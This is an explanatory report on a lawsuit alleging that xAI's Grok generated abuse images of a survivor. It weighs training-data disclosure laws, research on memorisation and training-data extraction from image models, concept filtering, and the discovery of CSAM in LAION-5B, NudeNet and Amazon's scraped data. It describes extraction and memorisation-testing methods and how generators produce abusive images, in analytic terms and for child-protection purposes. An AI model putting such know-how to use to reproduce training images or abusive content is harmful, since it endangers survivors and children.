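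No equivalent summary for the image models has come to light. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, searched for such documents up to 23 July 2026 and found them for image models from Adobe, Microsoft and Meta, but not for Aurora or Grok Imagine. The lack of a summary for Aurora may be lawful, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. Maynard also notes that companies fill in these forms themselves and that nobody has audited the figures.

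### California's disclosure law

California has a similar requirement in a law called AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level summary of their training data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of data, including public internet data and material from third parties.

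The company is also trying to have the law struck down. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. California replies that it is asking for factual, high-level information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to disclose.

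On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed, and the appeal number is 26-1591, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the parties on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. xAI must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions.

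The outcome matters little for Jane Doe 1, because a developer can comply with AB 2013 without listing individual pictures or reporting the results of a hash check. A fuller summary for Grok Imagine might show whether xAI used images from X and over what period, which would help trace one step of the possible route into training. Finding her images would require access to the training data itself.

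### Timing

Pictures from the surge were made too late to have been used in training the December 2024 release of Aurora or the version of Grok that generated them. Grok Imagine 1.0 came out so soon after the surge that xAI would have had very little time to collect the images and train on them. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 could more plausibly have been trained on them, although its training dates aren't public.

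The dates do fit for Grok 4.5. xAI's crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026, which covers the whole surge, and the company put the model on the EU market on 14 July. xAI says in the summary that it continues to refine the model on newer data, so the training data could also include material from after June.

CyberScoop's version of the reuse claim, that the model probably took in CSAM posted on X "over the past year", has the same timing problem. The year before the suit was filed began in August 2025, eight months after Aurora's release. An older post, for example from 2023, could have been in the training data for any of xAI's image models.

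### From one picture to a changed model

Selection also matters because a company can leave most of the material it is allowed to use out of a particular model. A developer building an image generator might want sharp photographs with accurate captions and discard most of what people post. It might exclude AI-generated pictures, since a model trained on them can pick up their faults, or it might include a great many. xAI hasn't disclosed which choices it made for Grok Imagine.

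The chance that a particular survivor's images entered training depends on how many of them were on X, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 20,000 unlawful images were on X when xAI collected its data, the filters caught 99% of them, and xAI selected one in ten of the rest, about 20 would enter training. If five of the original 20,000 showed that survivor, the chance that at least one of the five entered training would be about 0.5%, assuming each image was filtered and selected independently. If 500 of them showed the survivor, the chance would be about 40%.

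The real rates could be much higher or lower, and they would vary between pictures. A hash check would catch unaltered copies of Jane Doe 1's catalogued images more easily than new pictures Grok had made from them. Still, it's much more plausible that some abuse material from X reached training than that her images did. The lawyers' general description of a cycle requires only that some abuse material was used in training, but her own claim about recycled images requires that hers was.

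Companies can also use abusive material to train models that detect abuse. In its California report, X says the model that detects abuse on its platform was trained using earlier violations. A detector doesn't generate such material, so if a document showed that a company used abusive posts "for training", readers would need to check which model was trained. If xAI did train an image generator on such pictures, their effect would depend on how many there were, how often near copies of the same picture appeared in training, and what captions came with them. None of this information is public for Grok.

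## Could Grok depict a survivor without having been trained on her images?

Grok could depict Jane Doe 1 without having been trained on images of her, because a user could have uploaded an existing picture for Grok to edit. A Grok image of her is therefore weak evidence about the training data until someone establishes how Grok made it.

### Where her likeness could have come from

The simplest explanation is that Grok edited an existing photograph, which fits the complaint's description of the product well. The Star reports that the complaint accuses xAI of building Grok to turn real photographs of identifiable people into sexual content, which the company then posted directly to X. CyberScoop mentions another lawsuit, in which a man allegedly used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of his stepdaughter. He presumably supplied her picture, since a model is unlikely to have learned a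 private child's face.

Grok could also have drawn on its training. If xAI trained it on copies of Jane Doe 1's images, the model might have memorised one and reproduced it nearly unchanged, or it might have learned her features well enough to show her in a new scene. It could also have learned her face from lawful photographs, so a likeness that came from training would not have to come from CSAM.

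Image models can combine things they learned separately, so a model may be able to produce abusive images without having been trained on any. To depict a particular person, however, it would need her features from an upload or from training. Otherwise, the result would be an invented child, and any resemblance would be a coincidence.

Grok may not have made all of the images, either. Anyone can post a picture on X that they made with another company's model, or with an open-weight model running on their own computer. C3P's identification shows that the images were on X, but doesn't by itself show which program made them. A picture posted by Grok's account would be much easier to attribute.

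### How researchers measure memorisation

Generating a picture almost always introduces small differences, so researchers usually call an image memorised if the generated copy is similar enough to it, using a measure of similarity and a cut-off that they choose.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures pixel by pixel, on a scale from 0 for identical pictures to a maximum distance of 1. It counted anything within 0.15 as a copy. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original on average.

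Many other researchers use SSCD, a copy-detection program that turns each picture into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Identical pictures score 1. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) generated 20 pictures from each caption and counted the caption as memorised if at least one picture scored above 0.7 against the original training image. Earlier studies used 0.5, which also picks up partial copies, such as a reused background, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

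None of these tests is designed to measure whether a model has learned what someone looks like. When Nasr and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a picture that was clearly of him but wasn't close to any single training image, so they didn't count it as memorised. Stable Diffusion had presumably learned from many captioned photographs of him. It is unknown whether xAI had anything comparable for Jane Doe 1, but low rates of memorisation don't rule out that a model has learned someone's likeness.

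### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

A model is more likely to memorise a picture that is repeated in its dataset because it trains on that picture more often. In five passes through the dataset, the model trains five times on a picture that appears once and 500 times on a picture that appears 100 times.

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated pictures from 9,000 random captions in the model's training data and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5. The training images they matched had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a typical training image. The search covered less than 1% of the training data, so it probably missed many copies. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption had been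 used as the prompt, and the copied material came from other images in the dataset.

The same team also trained smaller models on celebrity portraits. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 portraits blatantly copied them, while one trained on the full collection produced faces similar but not identical to real ones. This suggests that a model is less likely to copy a picture that appears only once in a very large dataset.

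Nasr and colleagues looked for near copies of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, which the model was most likely to reproduce. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Pictures made from the same caption normally vary because each starts from different random noise, so the team flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were almost identical. They then compared those pictures with the training data.

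They found 94 copies by the pixel measure, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried to extract, even though they had chosen those with the most duplicates in the training data. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near duplicates among 160 million training images, and 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

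Google's larger Imagen model memorised more. The researchers extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images, or 2.3%, but they tried 350,000 on Stable Diffusion, so the results aren't directly comparable. Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, while the same approach failed on all 10,000 unusual images tried on Stable Diffusion. Repetition therefore matters a great deal, but a model can occasionally memorise an image that appears only once.

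These experiments started from captions in the training data, which ordinary users don't have. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 requests that real people had written. About 1.2% of the resulting pictures scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image. That figure may be too low because the researchers searched only about 40% of the dataset, or too high because plain textures caused some false matches.

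They also found that an image's captions matter as much as how often it is repeated in the training data. In experiments on smaller datasets, they repeated some images with the same caption and others with up to 20 different captions. More repetition increased copying when the caption stayed the same, but reduced it when the captions varied. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. Varying the captions seems to weaken the link between caption and picture.

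### What newer research has found

It isn't clear that newer image models memorise less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 3.0, which uses a different kind of network from earlier versions. Only 39 of 500 captions produced a picture that scored above 0.3, a low threshold, for similarity to the matching training image. But other researchers had assembled those captions to study memorisation in older versions, so version 3.0 could have memorised other pictures that this test would miss.

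Stable Diffusion and Imagen are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step. An autoregressive model builds a picture by predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. xAI has described Aurora as autoregressive, so research on such models may be more relevant to Grok.

The evidence so far suggests that large autoregressive models can memorise many of the images they are trained on. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) extracted 698 training images from one such model, 36 from another and 5 from a third, but none from smaller versions. For each model, they picked the 5,000 training images it predicted most accurately, gave it the opening part of each and had it complete the rest. The 698 images were about 14% of the candidates for that model, but a random sample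 would have given a far lower rate.

The method differs from the situation in the lawsuit because the researchers supplied part of the real picture, so they didn't show that a written request alone could reproduce it. Their models had also been trained on ImageNet, a research collection of just over a million photographs, whereas xAI says it trained Aurora on billions of examples. A model that goes through a small collection many times has more opportunity to memorise each picture.

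*Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) says memorisation is sometimes more pronounced in these models than in diffusion models. It cites Kowalczuk and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Combining things learned separately

A model doesn't need a training example of everything it can produce. The usual illustration, which appears in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), is a chair shaped like an avocado. A model trained on pictures of avocados and pictures of chairs can generate one even if its training data contained no avocado chairs. The request pushes the picture towards both ideas at once. This can fail if the part of the model that processes the words doesn't separate the two ideas properly.

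*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on some combinations of two visual properties and tested whether they could generate the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, for example, a model might train on 40 of the 100 pairs and have to generate the other 60. Training on more combinations helped more than training on more pictures of each one. Pictures from the open web cover an enormous variety of combinations, so a model trained on them should be rather good at producing new ones.

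*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) adds evidence that trained diffusion models already encode combinations that were not in their training data. However, its tests require the model to have already learned each separate element, and a particular person's face counts as an element. A model that has learned what faces look like in general can generate a plausible child, but it would reproduce a specific person whose images it was not trained on only by chance.

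### Removing abuse material from training data

This ability to combine ideas limits what a developer can achieve by removing CSAM from a dataset. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may still be able to produce CSAM if it has learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful sexual pictures of adults. For this reason, child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

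The researchers tested how well this filtering works using a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, because they couldn't lawfully or ethically experiment with CSAM. The best of more than 20 methods for detecting children found about 94% of the pictures that showed one. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, that would leave about 8.5 million pictures of children in the data. The team then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge the results. Filtering made the substitute harder to generate but far from impossible, and it also made harmless subjects such as playgrounds harder to generate. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a developer keeps the model's parameters private, and none when anyone can download them. The exact results may not carry over to CSAM because the test used a substitute.

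A developer could also try to remove all sexual content, but would first have to find it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that a classifier had scored as very likely to be sexual, but other researchers later showed that the model could still generate explicit images. In an earlier experiment that Creţu and colleagues describe, developers removed every picture of people from the training data and then couldn't get the model to produce a person. Few companies would want to sell an image generator that can't depict people.

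A model can produce abusive images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures. Grok's ability to produce such images therefore doesn't show that xAI trained it on CSAM, and an order to remove CSAM from the company's datasets might not stop Grok from generating more.

### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers helps show why it matters how Grok made an image. Suppose that, before anyone considers Grok's output, there is a 20% chance that Jane Doe 1's images were in the training data. If they were, there is a 90% chance that a Grok image of her would turn up. If they weren't, the chance is still 60%, because users can upload pictures.

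In 200 of 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, her images were in the training data, and Grok produced an image of her in 180 of them. In the other 800, her images weren't in the training data, and Grok produced an image of her in 480. Her images were therefore in the training data in 180 of the 660 cases where Grok produced an image of her, or about 27%. Learning that such an image exists raises the chance that Grok was trained on her images by only seven percentage points, from 20% to about 27%.

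Records might show that Grok made the image from text alone. If the chance of that is 50% when her images were in the training data and 1% when they weren't, it would happen in 100 of the 200 cases with training and 8 of the 800 without. Such records would therefore raise the chance that xAI trained on her images to about 93%.

Memorisation is rare, so 50% may be much too high. But the result depends on the ratio of the two figures, so 5% against 0.1% would also give 93%. The 1% needs more scrutiny, because it has to cover chance resemblance, a mistaken identification and records that miss an earlier upload. If those possibilities added up to 10% and the other figure stayed at 50%, the result would fall to 56%.

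If the records showed instead that a user had uploaded one of her pictures, the chance would stay near 20%, because a user could do that whether or not xAI had trained on other copies.

### Details that would help

The published accounts of the complaint leave out most of the details that would distinguish between these explanations.

| Detail | What it would suggest | Reported so far? |
|---|---|---|
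| A user supplied a picture of her | Editing | No |
| Text alone produced a near copy of a catalogued image | Memorisation | No |
| Text alone produced a recognisable new picture of her | A likeness learned from abuse images or other pictures | No |
| Unconnected users got almost the same picture without uploading one | Memorisation | No |
| The image keeps much of a catalogued picture's layout | Editing or memorisation | Possibly, depending on how C3P matched it |
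| Grok's own account posted the image | Grok made it | Alleged in general, not for a particular image |

The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that Grok generated images depicting both the plaintiff and the "series in which she is the victim". If the lawyers mean that the new images resemble particular catalogued ones, Grok is more likely to have edited an existing image or reproduced one memorised in training than to have created a new scene based on her general appearance.

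Investigators would need to see the whole conversation to establish that Grok worked from text alone. A request can contain only text and still refer to a picture the user uploaded several messages earlier, or to one in the X post the user was replying to.

An upload wouldn't rule out training either. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of small test pictures and had models fill it in. The results were much closer to the originals when the model had trained on those pictures. If Grok accurately restored part of a catalogued image that was missing from a user's upload, that would be evidence that it had trained on the image.

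### The argument from wide copying

Jane Doe 1's best reply is that average rates of memorisation don't apply to her, because her images are so widely copied. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, police submissions to NCMEC have included "hundreds of thousands of files". Researchers have found memorisation most often when images are repeated in the training data. If many copies of one picture reached xAI's dataset, Grok would be much more likely to have memorised it than an ordinary photograph.

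This is a good argument, but it depends on how many copies of the same picture were in the dataset. The files sent to NCMEC presumably include many different images and videos, and xAI could have removed many copies with a hash check. Varied captions could also have weakened memorisation.

Developers can also remove duplicates before training, though this normally leaves one copy of each image. Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on groups of heavily repeated images and found almost no copying, which they attributed to its developer having removed duplicates. xAI could therefore have trained Grok on a picture of Jane Doe 1 that the model can't reproduce, so failing to find memorised copies wouldn't disprove her claim.

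Wide copying also makes editing more likely, because more people have a picture they could upload. In the invented example, it would raise both the 60% and the 90% figures. The number of copies would therefore add little to her case unless she could also show that Grok had produced an image of her from text alone.

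## How was abuse material found in the LAION-5B dataset?

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel picked out the entries most likely to be abusive, compared them with hash lists, searched for similar pictures and had child-protection bodies confirm the results. He could do this only because LAION-5B, unlike Grok's training data, was public.

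### What was in the dataset

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022 so that academic researchers could study the kind of data that large companies kept private. The list contains no pictures, so developers who want to train a model on it have to download them from the linked websites.

The links came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the result. As Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explained in *LAION-5B* (2022), LAION's software searched the copied pages for pictures with alt text, the description a website can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. It downloaded each picture and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well the picture matched its description. LAION then dropped the poor matches, which removed about 90%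 of some 50 billion pictures. This check did nothing to keep out abuse images, because an illegal picture with an accurate description would score as well as a lawful one.

The software also scored each entry from 0 to 1 for how likely the picture was to be sexual, and flagged about 3% of the entries. LAION left those in, with their scores, so that users could decide whether to include them. It did try to remove illegal pictures, again using CLIP, but warned that harmful ones were likely to get through. It strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

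### Warnings before the study

Two years earlier, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a smaller dataset of about 414 million entries that LAION built in much the same way. They entered ordinary words on the dataset's search page and got a lot of pornography and pictures they considered illegal.

They also found that LAION's labels were unreliable. For one search word, 11,782 entries had a sexual term in the caption or web address, but LAION's software had labelled only 164 of those as sexual. The list of terms included words with innocent uses, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

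Birhane and colleagues warned that a model might memorise an illegal picture and reproduce it. They also pointed out that a picture deleted from a website may survive on the servers of researchers who downloaded it. But searching and looking at the results, as they did, couldn't show how many of the pictures were known CSAM.

Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). A news report archived by the AI Incident Database cites public chats in which LAION's leaders showed they knew their software might collect CSAM.

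### How Thiel searched

Thiel began investigating in September 2023 after a tip. Another researcher had seen words in a public dataset's image descriptions that suggested the dataset might contain CSAM, according to Fortune (2023).

Checking all 5.85 billion entries would have been a huge job, so Thiel used LAION's own scores to choose the ones most likely to be abusive. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he examined more than 32 million, or about one in 180.

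Thiel used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool, to compare pictures that were still online with catalogued abuse images. This produced 27 matches in the first segment of the dataset's multilingual part, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The team sent the links to C3P.

He also compared exact hashes, which match only unaltered copies. Investigators can't check a picture itself once its link has died, but they can still compare its hash with a list if someone recorded the hash while the picture was online.

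Thiel then used the confirmed matches to look for more. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. A nearest-neighbour search finds the entries whose numbers are closest to those of a given picture. Searches from the 27 matches gave 2,773 results, about 100 for each. This method can find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, as well as altered copies that a hash comparison missed. The results are only candidates, though, because a lawful picture can resemble an unlawful one.

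Thiel also used classifiers to help identify likely abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images and many new candidates that outside parties then verified.

The Stanford researchers didn't view any abuse images. They reported matches to NCMEC, and C3P confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The known images came from many kinds of websites, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

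### How many images there were

Thiel identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. Nobody ruled out the other 2,218. Some images appear more than once among the 1,008.

The 3,226 entries are about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion, and the 1,008 confirmed entries are about one in 5.8 million. Both figures are minimums, and the researchers called the count of 1,008 "a significant undercount". Many links no longer worked when Thiel checked them, so PhotoDNA couldn't examine those pictures. Hash lists contain only known material, and the searches for similar pictures could find only some of the rest. Thiel also did not examine most of the dataset.

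SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) concluded that the dataset probably contained thousands more. That is possible, but scaling up Thiel's count of 3,226 would not give the total, because he deliberately searched where abuse images were most likely to be. Multiplying it by 180 would give about 580,000, which is almost certainly far too high.

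### LAION's withdrawal and recount

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it provided only links and had used its own filters. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before Stanford published them.

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B. By then it had obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet, and 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had computed for the dataset's pictures in early 2023, so its staff didn't have to open any links.

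C3P's hashes gave 1,129 matches, the Internet Watch Foundation's gave 18 and Thiel's gave 1,714. Some links appeared in more than one set of matches. LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 that outside bodies had confirmed for Thiel.

| Count | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Entries Thiel suspected | No outside confirmation for about two thirds |
| 1,008 | Entries outside bodies confirmed | Includes repeats of the same picture |
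| 2,236 | Links LAION removed after matching hashes | Misses altered copies and uncatalogued images |

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands of such links. But LAION relied on exact hashes, so its check could find only unaltered copies of catalogued images. The check makes it unlikely that the dataset contained tens of thousands of those, but 2,236 isn't an upper bound on all the CSAM in the dataset. At least 1,400 of the hashes that Thiel supplied had no match, perhaps because websites had compressed the pictures again between LAION's download and his.

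LAION also estimates that about 1,228 of the removed links were already dead. This matters much less for models trained in 2022 than for anyone using the list now. LAION needed a picture to compute its hash, so nearly all the matched pictures must have been available to it at some point before spring 2023. Developers who downloaded the dataset in 2022 could have received many of them.

Re-LAION-5B has about 5.53 billion entries and comes in two versions. For the first version, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. For the second, it removed about 176 million, including most of the sexual pictures. LAION says that none of the matches scored below its cut-off for the first version, yet its log records 92 suspected images that did. A filter based on scores alone would have missed those 92, which is a good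 reason to use hash lists as well. LAION concluded that current filters aren't reliable enough on their own.

### Why one in 1.8 million can matter

The overall share of abuse images doesn't show how often any one picture appears. If 100 of the 3,226 entries were copies of the same picture, the share would still be one in 1.8 million, but a model would normally be much more likely to memorise that picture than one that appeared only once. The number of copies therefore matters much more to the person in the picture than the overall share does.

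LAION's recount also gives a rough idea of how likely a catalogued image is to be in a dataset of this size. The 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation produced 1,147 matches, or about one for every 14,000 hashes. At that rate, the chance that at least one of a survivor's images was in LAION-5B would be about 0.7% if the lists included 100 different files of them, and about 76% if they included 20,000.

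This calculation assumes that every file has the same, independent chance of being included. But images on ordinary websites are far more likely to be collected than those in hidden forums. The rate also covers only unaltered copies.

The calculation doesn't apply directly to Jane Doe 1. Police have sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of files in her case, but many could be identical copies, which share one exact hash. The example does show that having images on a hash list isn't enough to make it likely that a survivor's images were in a large scraped dataset, though having a very large number of different files on the list might be enough.

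### Copies and trained models

Taking LAION-5B offline didn't remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary precautions, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the article. The Stanford Internet Observatory said that an open dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the pictures.

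LAION urged users to delete the old dataset or clean their copies by comparing them with the new version, Re-LAION-5B, and deleting everything missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to suspected CSAM, because LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless links. LAION can't force users to delete or clean their copies.

Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, but anyone who already had the model could keep using it.

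The child-safety organisation Thorn has also named Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a model whose training data can contain CSAM. Thorn recommended removing such models from hosting sites in its analysis *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, published by Partnership on AI.

### Which versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION data

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models used three subsets of LAION-5B: the 2.32 billion English-language entries, a set of 170 million high-resolution pictures, and a set of pictures that a program had rated as attractive.

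LAION's recount found that 788 of the 1,714 matches from Thiel's hashes were in the English part of the dataset. This is strong evidence that suspected CSAM was in a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory went further and said that such models "are trained directly on CSAM". That is very likely true of the early versions, but the matches alone don't prove that any particular picture was used in training. Its link might have died before the developers tried to download it, or they might have trained on only part of the collection.

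Stability AI also used LAION data for version 2, but with more filtering. In November 2022, more than a year before Thiel's report, the company announced that it had removed sexual content from the training data to limit the model's ability to generate CSAM, according to Michigan Public. Most of the suspected images Thiel found had very high scores for sexual content, so such a filter should have removed most of them. It could still have missed some, because it screened for sexual content and not for known CSAM.

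Some users complained, and one called the change censorship. Michigan Public also cited a study in which researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. A more recent Stability AI model produced a higher proportion of sexual content.

### The allegation against Stability AI

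In July 2026, the plaintiffs in the Tennessee case used this history in their amended complaint. They allege that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing it had been trained on CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. They also allege that the company strengthened its safeguards in version 2, then weakened them because users objected.

The public evidence that early models trained on CSAM is much stronger than the evidence that Stability AI knew it at the time. Stable Diffusion was publicly available by October 2022, about 14 months before Thiel published his findings. Before then, Birhane and colleagues had warned about illegal pictures in LAION-400M, and Stability AI had helped fund LAION's work. These facts suggest that the company could have known of a risk, but they don't show that it knew the data contained CSAM when it released the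 model. Lieff Cabraser's statement describes the dataset as "known to contain CSAM", which is accurate now but doesn't establish who knew this in 2022.

The training allegation is also only indirectly connected to the pictures of the three Tennessee teenagers. The plaintiffs allege that the app used to make those pictures relied on Stability AI's tools, and the man who used it started from ordinary photographs. The app could have altered those photographs even if the model behind it had never been trained on CSAM. The proposed class against Stability AI accordingly covers people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual content through apps built on the company's models, regardless of what was in the training data.

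The allegation about safeguards may do more to explain how the pictures came to exist. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a classifier meant to block abusive images, but the model's parameters were public, so other developers could build versions without the classifier. Removing sexual pictures before training is harder to undo, although someone can still train a downloaded model on new sexual pictures. The plaintiffs argue that Stability AI knew how to limit its models this way and stopped doing so to attract users.

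In a statement to NPR, carried by Michigan Public, Stability AI said any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". It said it had put "robust safeguards" in place and worked with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. The quoted parts of the statement don't address whether its early models were trained on CSAM, or what the company knew about LAION's data when it released them.

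## Where else has such material been found, and how does the allegation compare?

Since the LAION-5B study, abuse images have turned up in at least two more collections gathered for AI. In October 2025, C3P reported finding hundreds of known or suspected abuse images in NudeNet, a set of pictures researchers use to train nudity detectors. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports about web data it had gathered for training.

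C3P and Amazon both had the data they were checking. Jane Doe 1's lawyers are instead working from images that Grok allegedly made, and nobody has publicly identified a dataset that contains pictures of her. The earlier findings make it likely that xAI's web data included some CSAM, but they are much weaker evidence that it included images of her abuse.

### The NudeNet collection

NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites. Starting in June 2019, anyone could download it from an academic file-sharing site.

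A mobile app developer uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing it contained child abuse material, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. The material was discovered when Google suspended his accounts for containing it. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, but couldn't get back into his accounts for months.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) analysed the collection with image-matching software and manual review. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* puts the total at nearly 680 images, which include confirmed CSAM, suspected CSAM and other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. For some of the others, the reviewers had to judge from appearance whether the person was a child.

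C3P looked only for abuse images it already knew of, so the collection may contain more. Even so, the 680 images are about one in 1,000 of the total, compared with about one in 1.8 million for the suspected entries in LAION-5B. Much of the difference probably comes from the collections' different purposes. NudeNet's compiler wanted nude pictures and took many from pornography sites, while LAION collected captioned pictures of every kind. The NudeNet rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in a general collection of web images.

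C3P also found more than 250 academic works connected with NudeNet, including some that only cited the dataset and others that used a classifier trained on it, which didn't necessarily involve handling the pictures. C3P looked more closely at 50 of the works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. If those 50 were typical, about 65 of the 250 would have used the pictures themselves, but C3P didn't explain how it chose the 50.

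C3P sent a removal notice to the file-sharing site, which no longer offers the images C3P identified. The notice couldn't remove copies that researchers had already downloaded. C3P's director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable". C3P recommended that anyone who distributes or uses a training dataset have it checked, if necessary by a body that can verify abuse images. It also recommended that university ethics boards ask researchers where their data came from.

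The models trained on NudeNet detect nudity and don't generate pictures, so the finding isn't a precedent for what Jane Doe 1 says Grok did. But the collection was public for about six years, and dozens of research groups probably used it, before C3P announced what was in it. The lack of any reported discovery in xAI's private data is therefore very weak evidence in the company's favour.

### Amazon's million reports

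Amazon found CSAM by using an automatic tool to compare data with hashes of known CSAM before training on it. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's investigation, NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. Amazon said it had removed the flagged items before training and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

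Amazon had set the tool to accept loose matches to miss as little as possible. Its spokesperson acknowledged that this produced "a high percentage of false positives". In a letter of 22 April to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that people had reviewed the 1,098,047 items the tool flagged in 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or about one in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

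The tool was more accurate than that ratio suggests. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned billions of publicly available items, but doesn't give an exact number. If it scanned five billion, the tool wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 4,600, while about one item in 1.1 million was confirmed CSAM. False matches therefore outnumbered real ones by about 250 to one. With collections this large, the number of unreviewed matches is a poor guide to how much abuse material is present.

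The confirmed total covers only known material, and Amazon did the review itself at a time when a lower figure would help answer criticism of its reports. But Amazon says it gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items, which gives an outside body some means of checking them.

### Why NCMEC couldn't use the reports

Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that when Amazon first sent the reports, they contained little or no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without those details, NCMEC couldn't trace a picture and have it taken down, and police couldn't use the report to look for an offender or a child in danger. US law doesn't require companies to include such details. NCMEC criticised Amazon publicly even though the company helps fund it and has a seat on its board.

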